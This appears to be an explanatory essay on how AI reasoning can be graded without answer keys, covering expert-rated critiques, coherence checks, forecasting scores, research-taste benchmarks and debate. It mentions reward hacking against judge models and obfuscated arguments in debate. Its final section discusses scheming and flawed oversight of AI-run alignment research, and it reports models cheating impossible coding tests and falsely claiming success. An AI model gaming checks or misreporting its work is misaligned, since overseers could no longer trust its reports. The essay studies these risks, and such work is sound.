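| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Rated critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Emery Cooper rated | 946 | 1,445 |

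For example, one position might be that the new bus lane cut traffic by 15%. One critique is that traffic also fell 14% over the same months of the previous year. This attacks the claim that the lane caused this year's fall, so its centrality is 1, and its strength might be 0.8. A second critique is only that the weather may have played a part. It attacks the same claim, but its strength is close to zero because the rubric gives almost no credit for generic remarks that anyone holding the position would already accept. Ten more such remarks would barely help, so the ratings favour the reasoning in Answer B over the long list in Answer C.

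Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which a critique refutes the whole position. A product of 0.25 means that someone who was certain of the position should now be 75% sure of it. Centrality and strength are often hard to separate. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some "extremely important" test. Approval voting does fail the test, but the test isn't important. One rater takes the target to be approval voting as a whole and gives 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another takes the target to be the narrower claim that approval voting passes the test, and gives 0.1 for centrality and 1 for strength. Both products are 0.1, so the raters agree on how far the critique refutes the whole position. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare raters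 or score models.

A model rewarded for the product would learn to include every objection it could think of. Under the rubric, a critique with nine bad objections and one good one normally gets the same product as the good objection alone, although the bad ones reduce its correctness and its overall rating.

A short item takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Some take more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. Experts first rate without seeing each other's scores or knowing who wrote the critique, though they can often tell when a language model wrote it. If their overall ratings are far apart, they discuss why. An expert who has overlooked something can then add a new rating with an explanation, and the dataset keeps the original rating.

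### Aunt Dahlia and the is/ought gap

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can prove a claim about what someone ought to do. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

On this view, both premises are factual, since one is that a person holds certain beliefs and the other is that those beliefs are true. If so, the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

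The better critique attacks the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, this premise has to imply that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, and that is a moral claim. Another critique mistakenly says that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks all moral claims are nonsense could accept it.

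Three experts gave the first critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. Its reasoning described the premise as "grammatically descriptive", which is nearly the right objection to the critique, but still concluded that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. It also gave the critique full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues list this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and call it a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Giving models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors.

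The bad critique looks good because it is short and clear, targets an important premise, and resembles a familiar objection to arguments of this kind. A rater has to check whether the objection applies to this premise. The example also suits the experts because they can settle it almost entirely by logic, without having to agree about morality.

### Measuring the distance between two raters

Cooper and colleagues use two measures to compare a model's ratings with a person's. The weighted pairwise ranking error looks only at the order in which the model puts critiques of the same position. For each pair, let h₁ be the expert's higher overall rating and h₂ the lower one. The model's loss is

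- 0 if it puts the two critiques in the same order as the expert
- (h₁ − h₂)/2 if it rates them equally
- h₁ − h₂ if it puts them in the opposite order.

The error is the loss averaged over the pairs for each position, then over all positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert thought were almost equally good adds little to the error.

Suppose Cooper gives the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 and 1, as she did, and gives an invented third critique 0.4. A model rates the three at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7:

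| Pair | Cooper's ratings | Model's ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad critique, good critique | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0 |
| Bad critique, third critique | 0, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Third critique, good critique | 0.4, 1 | 0.7, 0.95 | 0 |

The error is 0.4/3, or about 0.13, compared with 0.33 for a model that ordered the critiques at random. So a model can rate a worthless critique 0.9 and incur no error on a pair, as long as it rates the good one even slightly higher.

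The second measure, which the paper calls the custom weighted loss, does count mistakes like that. For any critique that is reasonably clear, it adds up the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the size of the difference. On the bad critique, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 in both the overall rating and the product, and by 1 in correctness. It matched her on the rest. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73, where 0 is perfect agreement.

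### How far experts agree

Three of the other raters each scored more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. All three came closer to her first ratings than GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, did on the same critiques:

| Rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

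The researchers also chose 52 critiques at random for a closer test. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their losses against the group's final average were between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards they were between 0.058 and 0.069, while GPT-5's was 0.169. The average included each person's own ratings, so the agreement looks a little better than it was.

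Most of the large disagreements came from raters reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and discussion usually brought two raters within 0.3 of each other. In one case, raters ended up giving a critique similar ratings for strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This is the most direct evidence that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. It would be stronger if the researchers had also measured how much the same raters disagreed about the conclusions. They could ask raters how likely a position is to be true before showing them the critiques, then check whether those who think it more likely rate the critiques lower.

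Three disagreements remained large, and one shows how a rater's own views can decide a rating. The position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call only the first free to walk. All four raters gave the critique 1 for centrality, but their strength ratings were 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. Its strength depends on how odd that distinction seems, and people who already think of freedom as the absence of interference may not find it odd.

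A similar problem arose with a position that choosing a deaf child through IVF is morally like deafening a newborn. The critique's point was that the chosen child would otherwise never have existed, and it relied on the view that an action is wrong only if it is worse for someone in particular. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. Counting those objections lowers the critique's score, and the raters didn't always agree on whether to count them or take the critique at face value.

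Cooper and colleagues found that differences of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have produced different results. The ratings seem more trustworthy for critiques that contain a mistake, as in the Aunt Dahlia case, than for critiques that appeal to intuition.

### One person's ratings

One objection is that LMCA measures agreement with Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 release. The release has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have only one rating.

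Part of this worry is about carelessness, which is fairly easy to fix. On the 52 test critiques, Cooper's first ratings had a loss of 0.123 against the group's final average. After she rechecked most of them, still without seeing the others' scores, the loss fell to 0.077. Evidently, one careful rater can get close to what this group would conclude after hours of discussion. A single rater also applies the same standard throughout, whereas some graders in a large pool are stricter than others.

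A bias that the whole group shares is harder to rule out. The other raters are colleagues or acquaintances who work on similar questions, use the same rubric and have talked through many of the same cases. If they all undervalue a certain style of argument, comparing their ratings will not reveal it.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) offers some evidence that trained people also agree about such things in another task, where players find a counterexample to a definition, repair the definition, and repeat. Well-trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample, but the researchers found significant convergence among both humans and models. Finding a counterexample is closer to the Aunt Dahlia case than to the one about freedom, though, so this is only weak evidence that people would agree about critiques that appeal to intuition.

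Whether the objection matters depends on how people use the ratings. Like the biases of judge models, one person's quirks matter most when two models are nearly equal or when a model trains on the ratings. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by researchers outside the group, uses LMCA to test whether a form of training changes how well models rate 747 of the critiques, with one person's ratings as the standard for every model. That is a reasonable way to check whether the training did any harm. Showing that a model had become a better judge of philosophy would require ratings from philosophers with quite different views, at least for a sample of the critiques.

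### How well language models rate arguments

In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error, 0.080. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and GPT-4o 0.146, while random ratings scored 0.173. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company. This could have turned out differently, because companies also train models to please users, which might make them rate weak critiques too generously.

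The 2026 release uses a simpler score, which Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal rater would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain noise. If the noise is random, the highest possible correlation is the square root of the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences in quality. Since 0.85² is about 0.72, a ceiling of 85 implies that roughly 28% of the variation is noise. The estimate can't account for biases that all the experts share, so a model could also reach 85 by copying those biases.

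LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent, and DTBench, a set of questions on decision theory. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Models with very different LMCA scores can get the same total. To reach 73.6, a model would need only 56 on LMCA if it had perfect scores on the other two tests, but 69 if it scored 80 on each. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models were still well below the ceiling on LMCA. Index scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and they loosely expected LMCA to stop separating the top models by about August 2027.

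Agreement between models and people looks weaker where the human judgments are less reliable. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open models compare pairs of arguments on 20 debate topics and say which was better in logic, in persuasiveness and in helping to resolve the disagreement. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with crowd workers with a kappa of 0.493. Repeating the test changed at most 7.75% of a model's verdicts, so random variation in the verdicts can't explain most of the disagreement with crowd workers. But only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed, or whether 0.493 is close to the best possible score. LMCA is more informative because its designers measured how much experts differ.

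### Does more thinking help?

Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that longer thinking made little difference to how well models judged arguments. They compared ten pairs of models in which only one member had the "thinking" that companies train into reasoning models. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, and each score had a margin of error of around 0.02. The researchers' best guess was that companies train this thinking mainly on maths and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

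However, all the models, including those without the extra thinking, had instructions to think step by step before giving a rating. So the comparison shows that trained thinking added little to ordinary written reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the written reasoning itself helped.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fills part of that gap by testing newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.0651 when it gave a rating straight away and 0.0501 when it reasoned first, a drop of almost a quarter. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, reasoning lowered the error only from 0.1082 to 0.0997. The test was small, but it suggests that a strong recent model rates arguments more accurately when it reasons first. It is still unclear whether the thinking that models are trained to do now helps more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The public leaderboard doesn't show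 this, because it runs every model at its maximum reasoning effort.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

In the same work, the researchers tested whether expert ratings can make a model a better judge. They trained Qwen 3.6-27B to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. The final rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 2, 0.3 to 3 and 0.2 to 7, the rating is 1 + 0.9 + 1.4, or 3.3. This rating is the same every time and takes very little compute. The training also requires only ratings from experts, which take much less work than written examples of good reasoning.

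The model was trained to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it was penalised less for putting probability on a digit near that rating than on one far away. If only its average rating had mattered, the model could have matched a middling expert rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained judge beat the original model on all five test sets. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one split, training lowered the error on the test critiques from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 in a later run with twelve passes through the data instead of three. That is close to the error of Opus 4.8 with reasoning, but the two figures come from different sets of critiques, and nobody has repeated the longer training on the other four splits.

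Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 that the expert had rated at 0.1 or below:

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Original judge: average rating | Original judge: rated 0.9 or above | Trained judge: rated 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the judge gave top marks to about 17 of the worthless critiques by models and 4 of those by people. Like other judge models, the original judge may have rewarded fluent writing instead of quality. The difference could also come partly from how the researchers built LMCA, because they deliberately looked for model-written critiques that judge models misgrade.

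A judge could avoid these mistakes by learning to mark down anything that sounds like a language model. The researchers therefore had the trained judge rate reworded versions of the critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the original model. When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, it did worse than the original model for two of the five divisions. Longer training seems to help here too, since the Mandarin error for the division they retrained fell from 0.084 to 0.055.

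These tests rule out memorisation of particular wording, but the judge could still be relying on cues that survive rewording, such as length. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues warned that the long critiques they had written were almost always strong, while those by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well for meaningless reasons. A harder test would use long, weak critiques by philosophers and short, strong ones by models. The judge also learned mostly from Cooper's ratings, so it should be tested on critiques that only other people have rated.

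The researchers hope to use judges like this one to reward models for writing better arguments, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. They haven't yet trained a model against the judge. The earlier medical experiments, in which a model increasingly earned credit that better judges rejected, support this concern. The trained judge has learned to reject the bad critiques that models write now, but a model in training would keep trying new ones. An obvious one to try would be an objection like the first reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument, which sounds right and attacks an important premise but doesn't apply. A judge that answers without reasoning has little chance to notice this flaw.

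Regular checks by experts would help here too. Rating 100 short critiques at 5 to 15 minutes each would take 8 to 25 hours.

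## Checks that need no answer key

Expert ratings take time and depend on who gives them, but some faults can be found without a rater. An auditor who doesn't know how much a shop sold can still notice that its monthly figures don't add up to its annual total.

Psychologists who study human judgement distinguish coherence, which is this kind of fit among a person's own judgements, from correspondence, which is agreement with the facts. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call these the gold standards of good judgement in *How generalizable is good judgment?*. When neither is available, they use two silver standards instead. Consistency means giving similar verdicts on similar cases, and discrimination means giving different verdicts on different cases.

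In one experiment, 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart. At least one estimate in each of those pairs must have been more than 10 points off, which we can tell without knowing anything about the patient. But a doctor could meet both silver standards by using only the patient's height, just as the lecturer who graded memos by word count was perfectly reliable.

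Mellers and colleagues also tested whether people who do well on one standard do well on the others. Their subjects included "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of the thousands of people who had predicted world events in a series of tournaments. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a scan is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman with a positive scan therefore has a 0.8/(0.8 + 9.5), or about 8%, chance of cancer, though many people guess far higher. Superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on coherence, consistency and discrimination. However, the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, which could explain some of the difference. Most earlier studies had also found only weak links between coherence and accuracy.

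### Probabilities that contradict each other

ACCoRD, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, measures coherence on conceptual questions. Papers on language models usually call this "consistency". Suppose A is the claim that insects feel pain and B is the claim that farming them is wrong. One copy of a model gives A a probability of 0.3, and another copy, which can't see that answer, gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. Whenever both claims are true, A is true, so "A and B" can't be more probable than A. The model has made a mistake, which a grader can detect without knowing anything about insects.

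Betting shows how large the mistake is. Suppose a bettor buys a ticket from the model for 30 cents that pays $1 if A is true, and sells it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true. She is now 10 cents ahead. If both claims are true, the two payments cancel. If only A is true, she gains another dollar, and if A is false, neither ticket pays. She profits in every case, and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. Here that is 5 cents, because the stakes of the two tickets total $2.

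ACCoRD's constraints come in 18 types, and each asks for either probabilities or an order of preference. A model that preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would fail a constraint on preferences. For probabilities, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten rules for checking forecasts, which give a good idea of what such constraints look like. Five of them are:

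| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.5 + 0.4, but 0.6 + 0.2 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 × 0.4, but 0.3 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.5 for A, but 0.8 given B and 0.6 given not B |

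Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints for ACCoRD, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. The checking matters because a faulty constraint would penalise sensible answers. For example, a constraint might require the probabilities of utilitarianism and its best-known rival to add up to 1. It would wrongly penalise a model that gave each theory a probability of 0.3, since both could be false.

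If a model's answers break a valid constraint, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one or how much the error matters. A small discrepancy may just be random variation between runs, so Paleka and colleagues count a negation check as failed only when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to about 1.1 or more. The wording of the prompt also affects coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a question about share prices could make a model's answers ten times as incoherent.

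Satisfying every constraint proves much less. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. His beliefs are perfectly consistent and absurd. A model that answered 0.5 to every question, without any reasoning, would pass every check in the table except the conditional one, which it would fail because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

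More coherent models do tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's share returns, and the models' rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence showed a clear difference between models in 101 of the 105 pairs, but accuracy did so in only 32. When Paleka and colleagues tested models in 2024, some conditional checks had correlations above 0.9 with accuracy, while others were of little use for predicting it. But more capable models are better at most things, so these correlations don't show that coherence makes a forecast accurate. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) adds that larger models are not always more coherent, and that lower coherence needn't make them worse reasoners overall.

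Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a forecaster by making its answers coherent. Their program asked it several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent. The forecaster did better on the checks the program used, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The study didn't involve training a model, but its result is a reason to be cautious about using coherence as a reward. If a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 to two statements that should be equally likely, it can remove the conflict by raising the first or lowering the second, and a coherence check accepts either change, regardless of which number was closer to the truth.

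Coherence checks apply to almost any question whose answer can be stated as a probability or a preference, including ethical questions and forecasts for the next century. But they don't test the argument behind the answer, so a model could pass while consistently overlooking the strongest objection to farming insects. They are also of little use for grading a research plan or a short story, whose quality can't be reduced to a few probabilities.

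### Questions with answers in a contested field

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has disputes that nobody expects to settle soon. In its best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, a person may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory tells her to take both, because her choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the action that is the best evidence of a good result. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, that means comparing

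- closed box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

and taking only the closed box.

Philosophers disagree about what she should do, but anyone who knows the theories can check what each one recommends. DTBench, another test in the index, relies on this. Its 407 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers and cover situations of this kind, such as an agent dealing with a copy of itself. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked every answer independently. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40%. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, so the test can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

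Another 130 questions are about a model's attitudes, for instance whether it would take one box or two. They have no correct answers and don't count towards the score, but they can show that a model's views have changed. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on games like the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two near-identical players each decide whether to cooperate. After training, 24 of its answers had switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory. Whether that is an improvement depends on which theory is right.

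Other fields have a technical part like this, so one could test whether a model knows what utilitarianism implies about a case, or can tell whether two legal principles conflict. Such tests measure how well a model works out a theory's consequences, which is a large part of reasoning well about it. They don't cover the choice between theories, so a model that scores 98% on DTBench might still be poor at arguing for one.

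### Waiting for the result

Many questions have no answer today but will have one later. A forecast is the simplest case, and researchers commonly grade it with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose in July a model gives a probability of 0.8 that the road with the new bus lane will carry fewer vehicles this October than last October. If traffic falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Someone who always answered 0.5 would get 0.25 each time.

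The Brier score rewards a model for reporting its real uncertainty, which right-or-wrong grading does not. If an event has a true probability p and the model reports q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model can't change p(1 − p), the part due to chance, so it gets the lowest and therefore best expected score by reporting p.

Luck still makes single results nearly useless. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster reports 0.7 and another 0.6. The better forecaster scores worse whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Even after 100 independent events of this kind, she will be ahead only about 84% of the time. A hundred questions about the same election would be much weaker evidence, since one surprise could decide most of them.

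The other problem is delay. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 coherence checks on forecasts that resolve by 2028, and the forecasts' accuracy won't be fully known until then. By that time, developers will have replaced the models many times. Researchers can test models on past events instead, but a model may have read about the outcome during training. For this reason, Andrews and Sarkar chose share returns from after the release of their main model.

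Strategy advice is harder to grade than a forecast because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If the city follows a memo's advice to close a street and accidents fall by 10%, they might have fallen by 12% with better crossings. Good advice can also turn out badly, and advice that the city ignores has no result to grade. A developer can require each memo to include forecasts, such as the expected number of accidents next year with and without the closure, and then score the forecast for whichever option the city chooses. Asking users six weeks later how the advice worked out is quicker, but people who were pleased or furious are probably more likely to reply.

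Graders can therefore use later outcomes to check forecasts and the predictions in a plan. Outcomes don't help them grade an answer about the trade-off between drivers and residents, or about whether it was wrong to break a promise to a dying relative. Like an answer key, outcomes also test only the conclusion. A model that copied its probabilities from a betting market would get good Brier scores with no reasoning of its own.

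### Choosing the next experiment

In AI research, the result of a choice may be known within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this to grade how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks sets an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data, and gives the result a numerical score. The model under test, called the "Researcher", describes an experiment. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It has up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used for training AI. Because the Coder is always the same, a model can't score higher by being a better programmer.

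Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same Coder and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model's grade is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model needed all 40 hours and the expert had matched it after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

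Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers varied greatly between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human one.

This is much better evidence than a judge model's opinion of a research plan, because a plan that only sounds good gets a poor result. But the transcripts show that a good result doesn't require every part of good reasoning. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much scores varied when nothing changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and models were generally worse than experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. Good scores didn't require new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions,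 and none contained a component new to the literature, although none of the human ones did either.

The tasks were also unusually easy to check. Scoring typically took less than ten minutes, and the Researcher could see its score on practice data after each experiment. When the practice data and scoring method were withheld on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had seen their own scores. Still, real research is more often like the version without scores.

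TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. *TastyBench* grades these choices by how quickly a paper later collects citations, but a paper can collect them because its topic is fashionable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) returned to human opinion, scoring models on how often they agreed with experienced researchers when comparing 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Models therefore look better than experts when graded on results, but worse when graded by experts. This is probably mainly because choosing an experiment and choosing a project are different skills, but it is also possible that the experts' preferences are a poor guide to which projects would succeed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the projects.

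### Two models argue before a judge

Debate is meant to make a judge's verdict more trustworthy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models defend opposite answers to a question and reply to each other in turn, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. In training, the winner gets the reward.

Debate relies on flaws being easier to check than to find. A model arguing against Answer C, the long list about the bus lane, would have an incentive to tell the quick reader that its 23% has no source and that traffic also fell the year before. He could check both points in a minute. If debate usually exposes false claims this way, a debater's best strategy is to argue for the right answer. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect players, a judge with limited time can correctly decide far more questions after a debate than after reading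 one side's argument.

The early experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters had read a long story that the judge hadn't, and they could show the judge quotations from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and judges. The judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

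In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helps the truthful side more when someone is arguing back.

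In these experiments, though, the debaters helped mainly by passing on facts that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Judges still did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, and results on the other tasks were mixed. All these models are now old, and stronger judges might make better use of a debate.

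Debate therefore seems best suited to questions that are laborious to check, such as whether a long report misuses its sources. It can also bring out objections to a philosophical argument that the judge would have missed. The judge must still decide how strong those objections are, and in a study by Misra and colleagues, judge models that ranked the arguments in whole debates often disagreed about their strength. On a question of taste, or one that depends on next year's events, the debaters may have no decisive evidence to offer.

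A deeper difficulty is that the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people defending a wrong answer built "obfuscated arguments", so long and tangled that their opponents couldn't say where the mistake was. Suppose that a case for the bus lane depends on 200 independent steps, each 99.5% likely to be right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the case probably fails somewhere. But an opponent who challenges any one step will almost certainly choose a sound one, and the judge will see a failed attack on a careful argument.

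The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) suggest different rules, under which one model breaks its case into smaller claims and the other gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. In the bus-lane case, the second model could say that every step is 99.5% likely and that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The bus-lane case doesn't meet that condition, because raising each step from 99.5% to 99.9% would raise the chance that all 200 are right from 37% to 82%.

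## What weak grading means for handing research to AI

AI companies already use agents to run experiments and write up the results. When the research is about making a future model safe, the company may rely on it to decide whether to release that model. Much of this work can't be checked against a known answer, so grading mistakes could affect that decision.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that handing alignment research to AI could end in catastrophe even if no model means to deceive anyone. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

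### How an assessment can be convincing and wrong

They have a particular plan in mind. Agents do alignment research, and people use it to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the next model, which then helps to assess the one after it. To keep sabotage out of the argument, they assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. The argument then has four premises:

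1. Alignment research includes tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
2. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
3. Those errors are correlated, so many studies can be wrong for the same reason.
4. Nobody can safely find the errors by deploying the model to see what happens.

If all four are true, an assessment could pass careful review and still be wrong.

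The first premise depends on what makes a task "fuzzy". A fuzzy task lacks the clear criteria of a crisp one, such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to grade. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a bus in a photo, though few people could define exactly what one looks like. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about fuzzy tasks on which people tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers can't put a model in charge of something dangerous to see how it behaves, so they use proxies, such as tests of honesty. They then have to judge how much a good result reveals about behaviour elsewhere, and combine many such results into one probability.

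To show that human judgement can fail in this way, the paper cites the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. That example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often this happens. In the forced-choice study of short arguments, a more measurable case, expert raters agreed with each other more often than they were right.

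The second premise can hold even if training improves the research. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts teaches the agent to avoid those 80. The reports now have a fifth as many errors, but reviewers catch none of the 20 that remain, so a clean review no longer shows that a report is correct. For the research to get worse, training would also have to create new errors that reviewers miss. Something like this happened in the medical rubric experiments, where better judges rejected a growing share of what a weak judge newly credited. The trained model still ended up better than the original on HealthBench.

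Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors that people overlook. An agent may make mistakes that no human would, such as saving a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested might see it. Agents also produce research faster than people can read it, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow. The paper's evidence from existing models is less worrying, because Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors of the kind they found are still fairly easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

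### Ten studies with one assumption in common

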